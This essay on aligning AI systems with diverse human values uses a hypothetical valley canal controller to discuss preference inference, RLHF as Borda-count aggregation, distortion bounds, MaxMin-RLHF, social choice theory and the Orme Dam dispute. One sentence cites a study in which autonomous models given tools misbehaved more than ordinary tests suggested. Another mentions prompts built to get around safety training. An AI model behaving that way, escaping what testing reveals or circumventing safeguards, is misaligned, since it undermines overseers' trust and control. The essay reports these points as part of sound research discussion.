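Even with the right features, behaviour is rarely consistent with only one set of values. Suppose the canal manager once gave up 2 units of steadiness to save a harvest delivery, and another time refused to give up 6. Both choices fit any weight on a delivery between 2 and 6 units of steadiness. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note this basic difficulty in inferring objectives from behaviour.

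Uncertainty about a weight often does no harm, because different weights can lead to the same decision. Any weight above 2, for example, rules out cutting a delivery for a gain of 2, so the controller can decide without determining whether the weight is 3 or 5. It needs to ask about the weight only when the values that remain possible would lead to different decisions.

Learning people's interests from their choices doesn't help when the choices are a poor guide. Pickers who accept a day with no guaranteed hours may not mind the risk, or they may have no other offer. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, points out that the same choice can express a deep commitment, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding, and argues that more records of behaviour can't show which one it was. Talking to the pickers would help, though someone would still have to judge which of their reasons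 should count.

### People who leave no evidence

A system can also draw the wrong conclusion from silence. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that in an assistance game, what a machine should learn from a person's action depends on what else the person might have done. Suppose the controller announces each planned cut, and expects people to phone nine times in ten if the cut would hurt them and one time in ten if it wouldn't. If it starts from even odds that the cut hurts anyone, one harvest without calls lowers its estimate to 10%. After a second, the estimate is about 1%, and the controller stops asking.

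If the pickers have no number to call, they will be silent whether or not the cut hurts them, so the odds should have stayed even. The error lies in the controller's assumption that everyone had a phone and knew whom to call, not in its arithmetic. Designers can correct this by recording who had a real chance to respond, and by treating the others' views as unknown instead of assuming they are content. They can also send someone to the orchard during the six weeks when the crew is there.

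Some interests leave no trace because nobody has ever had to act on them. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but didn't put there. A machine that infers preferences from the results of human effort would miss this one. The same might be true of groundwater under the valley until the wells run dry.

### Protecting an unfair arrangement

A rule against change protects whatever is already there. If the estate has taken most of the canal's water for twenty years and half of the small farm's trees are dead, a controller that penalised departures from current flows would be less likely to give the farm a fairer share. The method of Shah and colleagues could make matters worse by treating the estate's green orchards and the farm's dead trees as evidence of what people in the valley want, even though the surroundings mostly reflect the wishes of people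 who had the power to shape them.

Defenders can say that these methods are meant to prevent accidents and don't stop anyone from choosing reform. If the designers add a fairer division to the objective and give it enough weight, it will outweigh the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues accept that penalising every difference can hold back desirable change. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only changes for the worse, which would leave a machine freer to make improvements. But moving water to the farm is a change for the worse for the estate.

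The defence is fair, but it helps only people whose case the designers have already accepted. The penalty still disadvantages those the objective omits. Designers could reduce the problem by measuring change from a baseline they are willing to defend, such as each farm's legal entitlement, instead of last year's flows.

### The specification trap

Spizzirri's broader objection applies to any fixed set of values, whether designers write it down or a machine learns it. The argument combines three claims. First, facts about what people do can't establish what ought to matter. Second, important values conflict, and there is no common scale for ranking them. Third, a capable system changes the world it works in, so the meaning of its values shifts after training. Spizzirri argues that the known remedy for each problem runs into one of the others. For example, collecting more data on behaviour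 produces a record of conflicting values, described in terms that the system is making out of date.

In the valley, for example, some growers replace vegetables with orchards once the controller has made the water supply steadier. A missed week of water then kills trees that took years to grow instead of a single crop, so the weights learned when those growers planted vegetables are far too low.

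Assistance games may help, because the machine never treats its values as final. Spizzirri calls this a real improvement but says the machine is uncertain only about which utility function a person has, not about whether a utility function is the right way to describe what the person values. Spizzirri also finds regular retraining inadequate, because the system still pursues a fixed target between updates and the new data may carry over the old concepts. If the controller learns to offer the best future shifts to pickers who accept short days, their acceptance no longer shows that they are willing to lose the hours, and collecting more acceptances would make this harder to see.

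For the valley, this is a strong argument for regular reviews but a weaker one against learned values themselves. A review every winter would catch the new orchards, and an interviewer who asked pickers why they accept short days would soon find the problem with the shifts. The harm done between reviews depends on how fast the valley changes. Spizzirri accepts that fixed values are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, and mainly warns about systems that act much more independently. As evidence, the paper cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, in which advanced models given tools and more autonomy misbehaved far more often than ordinary tests had suggested. That is a good reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't show that fixed values caused the misbehaviour.

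Spizzirri instead proposes a system that develops its values through continuing contact with people and can revise the concepts behind those values as well as their weights. He leaves the design and experiments to later work, and concedes that such a system could drift away from human values or fall under someone's influence. In the valley, the town's engineers and the estate's manager would probably have the most influence, because they would deal with the controller every day, while the pickers would deal with it for only six weeks a year.

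## Combining the preferences of many people

If the controller learns mostly from the town's engineers and the estate's manager, the designers could correct this by asking everyone in the valley. They would then have to combine conflicting answers, because one canal can follow only one plan at a time. The usual method turns many people's choices into a single score, and a particular interest can disappear from that score as it did from the designers' own formula.

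### From choices to a score

Most developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, while keeping its behavior fairly close to what it was before. The valley's designers could do the same with pairs of weekly plans.

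To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(a) - u(b))}}$$

Here *u* is how good each option is for the person choosing. Someone who finds the options equally good picks at random. If *a* is better by 1 unit, the person chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 20, practically always. Training adjusts the scores used for *u* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It fits one set of scores to everybody, so it treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's inconsistency.

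### Ninety townspeople and ten farm workers

Suppose a plan would raise the well-being of each of 90 townspeople by 1 and lower that of each of 10 farm workers by 20. Total well-being would fall by 110, an average of 1.1 per person. The designers ask all 100 people to compare the plan with the present arrangement. The townspeople choose the plan 73% of the time and the farm workers almost never do, so about 66% of the comparisons favour the plan (0.9 × 0.731). The reward model scores the plan 0.65 higher than the present arrangement, and a controller trained on those scores adopts it.

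The size of the farm workers' loss hardly affects this result. If each of them lost 2 instead of 20, the plan would raise average well-being by 0.7, and 67% of comparisons would favour it. A tenfold difference in harm changes that percentage by only about one point, because a person can do no more than choose against the plan, however bad it is. Farm workers would have to make up almost a third of the people asked for most comparisons to go against the plan, but with a loss of 20 each, it lowers average well-being once they make up more than one in 21.

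The comparisons recorded only which option each person preferred, so the training averaged away the loss of 20 without anyone having judged it smaller than the town's gains.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a similar example about a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would slightly prefer to read something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. The change is slightly better for most students but much worse for those who need the grant to afford college.

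### Reward models and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people compare more than two options, a reward model trained this way ranks the options by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the share of comparisons it wins, on average, against the others.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that a reward model ranks options by how often they actually win on average. Training stops improving the fit only when each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and the predicted rate always rises with the option's score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every option any score. Real reward models have neither, so they follow this ranking only approximately.

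The Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. That can be a good way to find a compromise, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. The result also depends on which options are on the list.

Suppose 60 people in the valley want to keep the farm's gate open for a dry fortnight, 40 want to close it, and everyone answers without error. Keeping it open wins, 60% to 40%. Then someone adds a third option, closing the gate and charging the farm a small fee, which everyone thinks is slightly worse than simply closing it. Keeping the gate open still wins 60% of its comparisons. Closing it without the fee wins 40% against the open gate and 100% against the version with the fee, an average of 70%, so it now comes first even though nobody has changed their mind.

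The estate's manager could get this result on purpose by suggesting extra options. Halpern and colleagues point out that it can also happen by accident with language models, because a model asked for several responses often produces many versions of the same answer. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count, for instance by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last.

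Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and treat the minority's answers as noise. Halpern and colleagues show that this produces another voting rule, Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. In the valley, the 66% would be recorded only as a win for the plan, with no sign that anyone had objected.

### Why more comparisons don't help

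Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average well-being from comparisons alone, however many are collected. In the valley, if people chose without error, 90% would favour the plan whether each farm worker stood to lose 2 or 20. The comparisons would be identical, but the plan would raise average well-being if the loss were 2 and lower it if the loss were 20.

They also show that the usual training does work if people's opinions vary in the same way around every option, because the reward model then ranks options by average well-being. This may be roughly true for differences of taste, but it isn't true for a plan that ruins one small group and barely affects anyone else.

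Their own method fits a range of scores to each option instead of a single number, and a wide range indicates possible disagreement. They tested it on a public dataset in which people had judged some chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The method detected the mixture. They then gave each response a score near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, the reward model preferred the harmful response in 13% of cases, down from 25%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by two percentage points.

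Scoring the valley's plan by the bottom of the range would probably rule it out too, provided the residents had compared it with enough other options to reveal the split. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A resident who would be furious at any change to the canal could look the same in the data as a farm worker facing ruin.

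### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average well-being to the average the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that average well-being may be only half of what was possible. They measure each person's well-being from 0 to 1 and use a number *β* to represent how reliably people choose what is better for them.

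The valley example fits if a farm worker's loss of 20 becomes 1 on the new scale, a townsperson's gain becomes 0.05, and *β* is 20. Average well-being is then 0.1 under the present arrangement and 0.045 under the plan, a ratio of 2.2. If there were 31 farm workers and 69 townspeople, the plan would still win just over half of the comparisons, and the ratio would be 9.

When each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

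$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

if there are many options. This comes to about 10 when *β* is 20. The proof imagines a few people who care intensely about one option and a majority who mildly prefer all the others, in numbers that make every comparison come out even. The data then look the same whichever option is the special one, so any method can only guess.

RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Its distortion is at least about *β* when *β* is large, and it can grow exponentially with *β* if developers require the trained model to stay close to the original. A reward model is most accurate about the pairs that people compared most often. Suppose residents mostly compared other plans with a new reservoir, but the controller has to stay close to current practice, so it can't build one. It must choose between two ordinary plans that hardly anyone compared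 with each other, using scores that mainly reflect how each compared with the reservoir.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't use scores, looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted mix. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the limit above, even when the trained model has to stay close to the original. This is an advantage over RLHF, but it wouldn't help the farm workers, because with only two options Nash learning also picks the one that wins 66% of comparisons.

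All these results assume that everyone chooses with the same reliability, so a farm worker who misread half the questions would look like someone with little at stake.

### Keeping the groups apart

If the designers knew which answers came from farm workers, they could see that one group opposed the plan almost unanimously, but they would still have trouble measuring its loss. Suppose the farm workers reject the plan in all of 1,000 comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the designers can be 95% confident only that each of the ten workers loses at least about 6 units, for a total of about 60, which is less than the town's gain of 90. Showing that each loses more than 9, enough to outweigh that gain, would take about 24,000 such comparisons. The designers need that precision if their rule adds up well-being, but they only need to identify the worst-off group if their rule protects it.

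*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the maximin rule to groups of people. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their answers. It then retrains each model on the answers of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, it trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is doing worst.

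In one test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to write film reviews. They constructed preference data for two groups, with 80% of the data favouring positive reviews and 20% favouring short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews regardless of length, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger test, they used GPT-4 to simulate people's choices. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted the larger group's choices correctly 72% of the time and the smaller group's only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

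They then compared the trained models with the original, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives results for one pair of groups.

| Training | Wins, larger group's preferences | Wins, smaller group's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, groups equal | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward model, ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Here the smaller group gained without any loss to the larger one, because one response can suit two tastes, as a short, cheerful review does. The valley's plan can't suit both the town and the farm if the town's gain comes from the farm's water. The comparison also used only 50 prompts, and neither test involved real people.

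MaxMin-RLHF requires a record of who gave each answer, the number of groups to look for, and a common zero point for the groups' scores. Comparisons reveal only the difference between two options for one group, so adding 30 to all of a group's scores fits its choices equally well. If the present arrangement counts as zero for everyone, the plan scores 1 for the town and −20 for the farm workers, and maximin selects the present arrangement. But if the farm workers' scores are 30 for the present arrangement and 10 for the plan, the town, at 0 and 1, is worse off under both, and maximin selects the plan. The designers have to choose the zero point on grounds other than the data.

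A chatbot's developers can avoid some of these conflicts by training a separate model for each group and giving each user the one that fits. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a whole society, again using named values. Each person compares pairs of behaviours, once for each value and once overall. From these answers, the method learns one shared meaning for each value, sorts people into groups that weight the values differently, and learns a way of acting for each group. In the valley, people might agree on what a secure harvest is but disagree about how much it matters.

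This requires near-agreement on what each value means, and a great many answers. The tests used 15 simulated agents in a firefighting game and 28 in a driving game. In the firefighting game, the learned groups predicted their members' choices about 97% of the time, against 92% for an earlier method. An earlier version of the new method, for single decisions, has been tried on real-world data. The new method describes a disagreement well, which would help the farm workers make their case. But it doesn't settle the disagreement, and the valley has to run its canal the same way for the town and the farm.

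### What voting theory adds

Economists and political scientists studied how to combine preferences long before RLHF, in a field called social choice theory. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that AI developers should use that work instead of adopting a voting rule by accident.

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He asked that a method work for any set of rankings and always give a consistent order. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking should put A above B, and the order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that the only methods that meet all these requirements let one person decide everything. Most theorists therefore give up the last requirement. Without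 it, a third option that nobody wants can change the order of the other two, as happened in the gate example.

Reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and a method called ranked pairs each produce a different winner. A developer who picks one of these rules makes a political choice, and social choice theory at least describes what each choice involves.

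The theory is less helpful for measuring the size of a loss, because ranked ballots, like pairwise comparisons, don't show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose how to respond, for example with numerical ratings or in their own words. Ratings would let a farm worker report that the plan is disastrous, but they would also let anyone exaggerate.

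When developers can't reach everyone a system affects, they have to choose who gives feedback. They have mostly recruited people through online work platforms. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Someone else would have to speak for young children and animals.

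### Food donations in Pittsburgh

*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, applied several of these ideas with the people involved in 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers collect surplus food from shops and other donors and drive it to organisations that feed people. The charity's staff had to decide which organisation should receive each donation. Choosing a nearby one saves the volunteer time, but one farther away may serve poorer people or have received nothing for weeks.

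Lee and colleagues asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to build models of their own priorities. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty, access to food, the organisation's size and the date of its last donation. A program learned the person's priorities from these choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and they picked the model that represented them better. When a donation arrived, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings into a recommendation for the staff.

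The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average, they gave the staff nearly half of the voting weight and the recipient organisations about a quarter. Volunteers and donors shared the rest, with donors getting the least.

Lee and colleagues ran the combined system on records of past donations and compared its choices with the staff's. The system sent more food to organisations in poorer areas and spread donations more evenly, without making the volunteers' trips longer on average. Participants also felt the process was fairer, and some of the staff discovered inconsistencies in their own decisions.

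This is better evidence than the simulations, because the participants had real interests in the outcome and could inspect the models used to vote on their behalf. But few people took part, and the comparison used old records rather than new deliveries. A misdirected donation is also a much smaller loss than a failed farm. Recipient organisations represented the people who ate the food, who had no models of their own.

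The same Borda count that hid the farm workers' loss worked reasonably well here, probably because the participants already cared about need and the features included poverty. A volunteer who preferred short drives could still build a model that favoured a poorer neighbourhood, whereas the townspeople in the 90-and-10 example answer only for themselves.

### Asking the public about AI systems

Developers of language models have tried consultation on a larger scale. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model uses it to judge responses during training, replacing many of the human comparisons. Anthropic's staff wrote the original list. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles and vote on one another's. The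 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers kept statements that had support across the different groups of opinion, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting list. The model performed about as well in tests of language and mathematics as one trained on the company's own list, and it showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories. Requiring support across groups protects a minority more than a simple majority vote does, but it also removes statements that divide people. Among those removed were one putting the common good ahead of individual rights and another putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The public's list therefore contained no instruction on the question that matters most to the farm workers, and the developer had to decide.

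Later consultations have also been advisory. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries on how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its published rules and changed some of the rules, but the company decided which changes to make.

### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, questions whether developers should combine preferences at all. They argue that doing so overlooks how contested people's values are and confuses two kinds of judgement. Someone comparing two plans may report which one they prefer, all things considered, or which one better fits the standards for that kind of decision. A townsperson might prefer the plan that takes the farm's water but also think a canal controller shouldn't be allowed to take it. The usual comparison records only one answer, without showing which kind of judgement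 it reflects.

Their alternative draws on contractualism, the moral theory that Scanlon used to defend the technician trapped in the television station. They would align many systems, each with norms that people agree it should follow, instead of aligning one powerful system with the summed preferences of humanity. The norms would depend on the system's role. A canal controller, for example, might have to leave every farm enough water to keep its crop alive, except when it needed to protect drinking supplies. A system that only drafts letters would need quite different rules.

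This handles the 90-and-10 case easily, because a farm worker's objection to losing 20 is far stronger than any one townsperson's objection to missing a gain of 1. The difference is large enough that a rough estimate of the loss will do.

The proposal has a more serious problem with what counts as agreement. If people actually have to agree, the result depends on who can hold out longer. The estate can wait through a dry season while negotiations continue, and the farm can't, so the farm may accept a rule it has good reason to resent. If the norms are instead those that people *would* accept under fair conditions, somebody has to work out what those norms are, and may favour the ones they already liked. They must also compare one group's stakes with another's, which seemed to happen automatically when preferences were added up.

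Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda rather than a decisive case, and the difficulty doesn't defeat it. Unlike a reward model's scores, a proposed norm is at least a sentence that the farm workers can read and dispute. Stakes are also easier to compare when they are very unequal. But in close cases, such as the heatwave in which twelve households depended on medical equipment, people who agree on the general norm could still disagree about what the controller should do that afternoon.

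### A consultation in winter

Suppose the valley holds its consultation in winter, when the picking crew is away. Neither asking more residents nor using better software will bring in the crew's views. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a response can satisfy the person who asked for it and harm someone who is absent.

Including the crew might not be enough either. Suppose it has 30 pickers and the plan would lower each picker's well-being by 20, as it would for each farm worker. If all 130 people took part, about 51% of the comparisons would still favour the plan, although average well-being would fall by almost 5.5. The crew would be outvoted, and Nash learning would give the same result.

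Methods that look for groups can protect only those that appear in the data, so they would do worse if the crew were missing from it. MaxMin-RLHF would then treat the farm workers as the worst-off group. It could protect the farm's water by choosing a plan that cuts power to the packing shed instead, and its scores would show no harm to anyone.

The Pittsburgh method has an advantage here because a model can vote when its owner is away. The designers could visit the orchard during harvest and help pickers build models that would take part in decisions all year. The result would still depend on how much weight each group received. Suppose the controller must close the farm's gate, slow the town's pumps or cut power to the shed. The town ranks cutting power first, closing the gate second and slowing the pumps last. The estate ranks closing the gate first, slowing the pumps second and cutting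 power last. The farm ranks slowing the pumps first, cutting power second and closing the gate last. The crew objects only to cutting power. Each model gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second, except the crew's, which gives 1.5 to each of the two options the crew accepts.

| Weights (town, estate, farm, crew) | Close the gate | Slow the pumps | Cut the shed's power |
|---|---|---|---|
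| 50%, 20%, 15%, 15% | 1.125 | 0.725 | 1.15 |
| 35%, 20%, 15%, 30% | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

With the smaller share, the crew loses its afternoons, and with the larger one, it keeps them but the farm loses its water. Slower pumps for the town would do the least harm, but they aren't chosen in either case. The town ranks them last, and a Borda count uses only that ranking, without accounting for the fact that slower pumps would be only a nuisance.

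A public consultation like Anthropic's would probably miss the crew if it sampled residents, since many pickers live elsewhere or come from abroad. Delegation suits them better, because before leaving they could choose someone to attend the winter meeting or give their say to a union. An agreed norm could also protect people whom nobody can consult yet, such as next year's crew. For example, a rule that the controller may not cancel paid work without a day's notice applies to whoever is picking, although someone at the meeting has to think of proposing it.

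Whichever method the designers choose, they will need the pickers' names. Only the estate has a list of them, and it saves money on wages whenever the controller sends pickers home.

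## Considerations that resist being given a number

Qualitative considerations are reasons for or against an outcome that people give in words and nobody has turned into a quantity. Suppose the designers get the pickers' names anyway and interview everyone in the valley. A picker tells them that she needs to know by breakfast whether there will be work that day. The farmer says that silt blocks his ditch after a strong west wind. His mother says that her parents' graves lie beside the orchard and that she wouldn't give them up for any amount of money.

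People who object to putting a number on a consideration may mean that it is hard to measure, that only local people know about it, or that it can't be ranked on the same scale as money or output. More fieldwork can solve a measurement problem, and giving local people some control helps when they know things the designers don't. If there is no common scale, the designers may have to leave part of the choice outside the objective function.

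### Putting numbers on priorities

The picker's need for notice is hard to measure, but interviewers could ask how much pay she would give up for a day's warning. In *Integrating artificial and collective intelligence in hydro-economic modeling for sustainable irrigation*, Polo-Murcia, García-Mollá and Terán-Chaves similarly turned people's judgments into numbers for small farms in northern Colombia. Eighteen stakeholders compared ways of adapting to drought, using criteria such as community acceptance and fairness between areas. Twelve scientists then scored four crops on how well they suited the preferred strategies. The model turned those scores into weights, kept a range around each weight to reflect the scientists' disagreements, and planned land and water use for 168 households.

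In one scenario, stronger social weights raised the average household's score from $8,334 to $11,427, while its net income stayed close to $5,050. Almost all of the rise came from the social term, whose scale the researchers chose, so the higher score doesn't mean that anyone was $3,000 better off. The exercise still showed that households in this scenario could follow the stakeholders' priorities with hardly any loss of income.

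### What people on the spot know

The farmer's ditch is easy to measure once someone knows to look at it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner can't collect all such facts about particular times and places, partly because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter locally. He wanted the people on the spot to make the decisions, using prices to learn what they needed to know about everyone else. If the farm could sell its water week by week, it would sell cheaply when silt blocked the ditch, and the controller wouldn't need to know about the silt.

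Hayek relied on prices to rank local concerns, so his argument gives no reason to think that they resist ranking. Prices also do little for the crew, because it has no water to sell.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described what can happen when planners ignore local detail. His best-known example, retold in *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026), is the scientific forestry that began in eighteenth-century Germany. Foresters planted timber trees in regular rows and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production and tax revenue rose, and other countries copied the method. But the new forests had lost the leaf litter and plant variety that kept the soil healthy, and they suffered more from storms and disease. The damage took several generations to appear.

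In the valley, the farmer could have the right to delay a delivery without explaining why. That would use his knowledge of the ditch, but he might also hold back water for worse reasons, so the designers would probably want to limit how often he could delay one.

### Incomparability and parity

Neither a survey nor a market would settle how many litres of water a family's graves are worth. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common unit measures them. People can often rank things without such a unit. For example, most would rather lose a photograph of a friend than the friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses a stricter term, incomparable, for two things when no positive comparison between them is true, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

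The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, in which someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but that doesn't seem right. Rabinowicz uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's name for this reasoning, the small-improvement argument. It is a problem for objective functions because no single score can reproduce the pattern. If neither the law (*L*) nor the clarinet (*C*) scores higher, their scores are equal, so any improvement to the legal career puts it ahead:

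$$S(L) = S(C) \ \text{ and } \ S(L^{+}) > S(L) \quad \Rightarrow \quad S(L^{+}) > S(C)$$

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that such pairs are comparable in a fourth way: besides being better, worse or equally good, two things can be "on a par". In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, she describes her case as an argument by elimination, which includes ruling out that one of the usual three relations holds and we just don't know which.

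*Value Relations* (2008) sets out part of her argument, which uses a chain of small steps. In the valley, the chain starts with something clearly worse than a steady water supply for the town, such as the survival of one sick tree on the farm. Because it is worse, it is comparable with the town's supply. Each step then improves it slightly in one respect, until it becomes the survival of the whole farm. If no small step can turn a comparable thing into an incomparable one, the farm's survival must also be comparable with the town's supply.

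Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's chain argument looks like the old puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, until no sand is left. If "comparable" is vague, the argument is probably a version of that puzzle. If the word is precise, Elson argues, the argument either assumes what Chang wants to prove or fails to persuade anyone who doubts it.

Designers can work around this dispute by using a range of weights. For example, a storage pond might make the valley's supply steadier but cover the family's graves, and reasonable people might value keeping the graves at between 2 and 6 units of steadiness.

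| Plan | Steadiness | Graves kept? | Score at weight 2 | Score at weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 10 | No | 10 | 10 |
| Slightly better pond | 11 | No | 11 | 11 |
| Repair the old canal | 6 | Yes | 8 | 12 |
| Patch the old canal | 3 | Yes | 5 | 9 |

The better pond beats the ordinary one at every weight, but neither pond beats the repairs at every weight, which is the pattern Raz described. The controller can discard the ordinary pond and the patching, because another plan beats each of them at every weight, and leave people to choose between the better pond and the repairs. This works only if the family accepts some weight between 2 and 6, and the farmer's mother has said that she wouldn't accept any.

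### The Orme Dam

The Yavapai people of Arizona took the same position against the federal government. For more than 40 years, the Bureau of Reclamation, which builds dams in the American West, planned to build Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet. The reservoir would have flooded most of the small Fort McDowell reservation, including the tribe's cemetery. In *The Struggle for Water*, Espeland describes how the dispute changed the agency's engineers, its newer planners and the Yavapai.

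For the first 30 years, none of the agency's documents on the project mentioned the Yavapai, according to Espeland (1994) in *Legally Mediated Identity*. That changed because of the National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, which requires federal agencies to publish the expected effects of major projects and to compare a range of alternatives, including doing nothing. The agency's first analysis of the effects on the Yavapai, in 1976, concluded that they would probably survive the move because they had survived earlier ones.

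After a public outcry, the agency began a new study in 1978 and put planners, sociologists and biologists in charge. Espeland worked on it for a year as a social analyst. They wanted a procedure that would include everyone's interests and hold up in court. The study assigned numbers to the dam's effects in three places. A benefit-cost analysis put a price on the land, a survey of public values turned people's preferences into a score, and a "Social Well-Being Account" rated and weighted social effects. That account put moving the Yavapai on the same scale as reducing floods and moving some non-Indian residents.

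Most Yavapai cooperated with the study and gave long interviews, but they refused to negotiate a price. "The land is our mother," one teenager told Espeland. "You don't sell your mother." Some officials thought they were holding out for more money. In a review of the book, Dobbin (1999) adds that the older engineers couldn't understand why the Yavapai were indifferent to the dam's benefits, and kept repeating what those benefits were.

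The planners did produce numbers, and even gave the land a large weight, so difficulty of measurement doesn't explain the refusal. Local knowledge explains some of it. Few white residents knew that in 1875 the army had marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles in winter to another reservation, or that many had died on the way. The final social report described this history briefly, but the environmental impact statement left it out. The procedure also gave credentialed experts more authority than people who knew the place from experience.

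The Yavapai also objected that the agency was about to break President Theodore Roosevelt's promise, made in the order creating the reservation, that they would never again have to leave. Espeland argues that a procedure built to compare future consequences has difficulty with promises and past wrongs. A planner could add a term for each promise a plan would break, so this is less of an obstacle than she suggests. But someone would then have to decide how many acre-feet of water a broken promise was worth, and the Yavapai rejected that kind of exchange.

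The Yavapai's position doesn't fit the strict definition of incomparability, though, because they could rank the options. They preferred the land to $33 million and, by their own account, to any other sum. Espeland, following Raz, explains their refusal to sell by saying that some relationships depend on not being for sale. Someone who would sell a friend at the right price isn't really a friend, and putting a price on the land was likewise incompatible with being Yavapai as they understood it. A larger weight in the Social Well-Being Account therefore wouldn't have met their objection. Espeland (2002) concludes in *Lessons learned from a small native American community* that how people express a value can matter as much as how highly they value something.

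In September 1981, nearly 100 Yavapai, about a quarter of the community, walked 32 miles through the desert to the state capitol to protest the proposed Orme Dam. The march drew wide and sympathetic news coverage. Later that year, Interior Secretary James Watt decided against the dam, and the government chose instead to raise one existing dam, replace another and build a new one elsewhere. Espeland believes that without the legal requirement to study alternatives, nobody would have devised this compromise and the agency would surely have built Orme Dam.

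It is hard to tell how much the scoring contributed. *Bureaucratizing Democracy, Democratizing Bureaucracy* (2000) finds that the agency's decision models brought more groups into its decisions but strictly controlled how those groups could express their values. Even this was an improvement for the Yavapai, who had not been heard for three decades.

### The reply that every decision implies a trade-off

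Economists have a strong reply to the Yavapai. To protect the reservation, the government gives up money and water it could have used elsewhere, so the decision implies a price. If Orme Dam would have brought net benefits of $100 million, for instance, rejecting it implies that the land is worth at least that much. On this view, officials who refuse to name a price still use one, and are likely to use it inconsistently.

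Inconsistency can be wasteful. Suppose a valley community spends $50,000 one year to save an old orchard, and the next year refuses to spend $20,000 to save another just like it. If it had made the opposite choice each year, it would still have saved one orchard and would have spent $30,000 less.

The argument works for interchangeable orchards. If one contains the family's graves, the valley may have good reason to spend more on it, and the two decisions needn't be inconsistent. The Yavapai likewise said they could have this relationship only with their ancestral land, so comparable land elsewhere wouldn't replace it.

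A single decision also gives only a limit on the price. Someone who turns down $33 million either wants more or won't sell at all, and officials in Arizona guessed wrong about which. An analyst who records the land's value as $33 million assumes that a larger offer would succeed.

Governments sometimes decide such questions without pricing everything involved. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush signed a law to restore the Elwha River in Washington State, where two dams blocked the fish. *The role of ecosystem valuation in environmental decision making* (Gowan, 2005) finds that estimates of the ecosystem's value played only a minor part in the decision to remove the dams. Gowan adds that participants in hydropower dam licensing generally don't rely on such estimates to decide how much to do for the environment.

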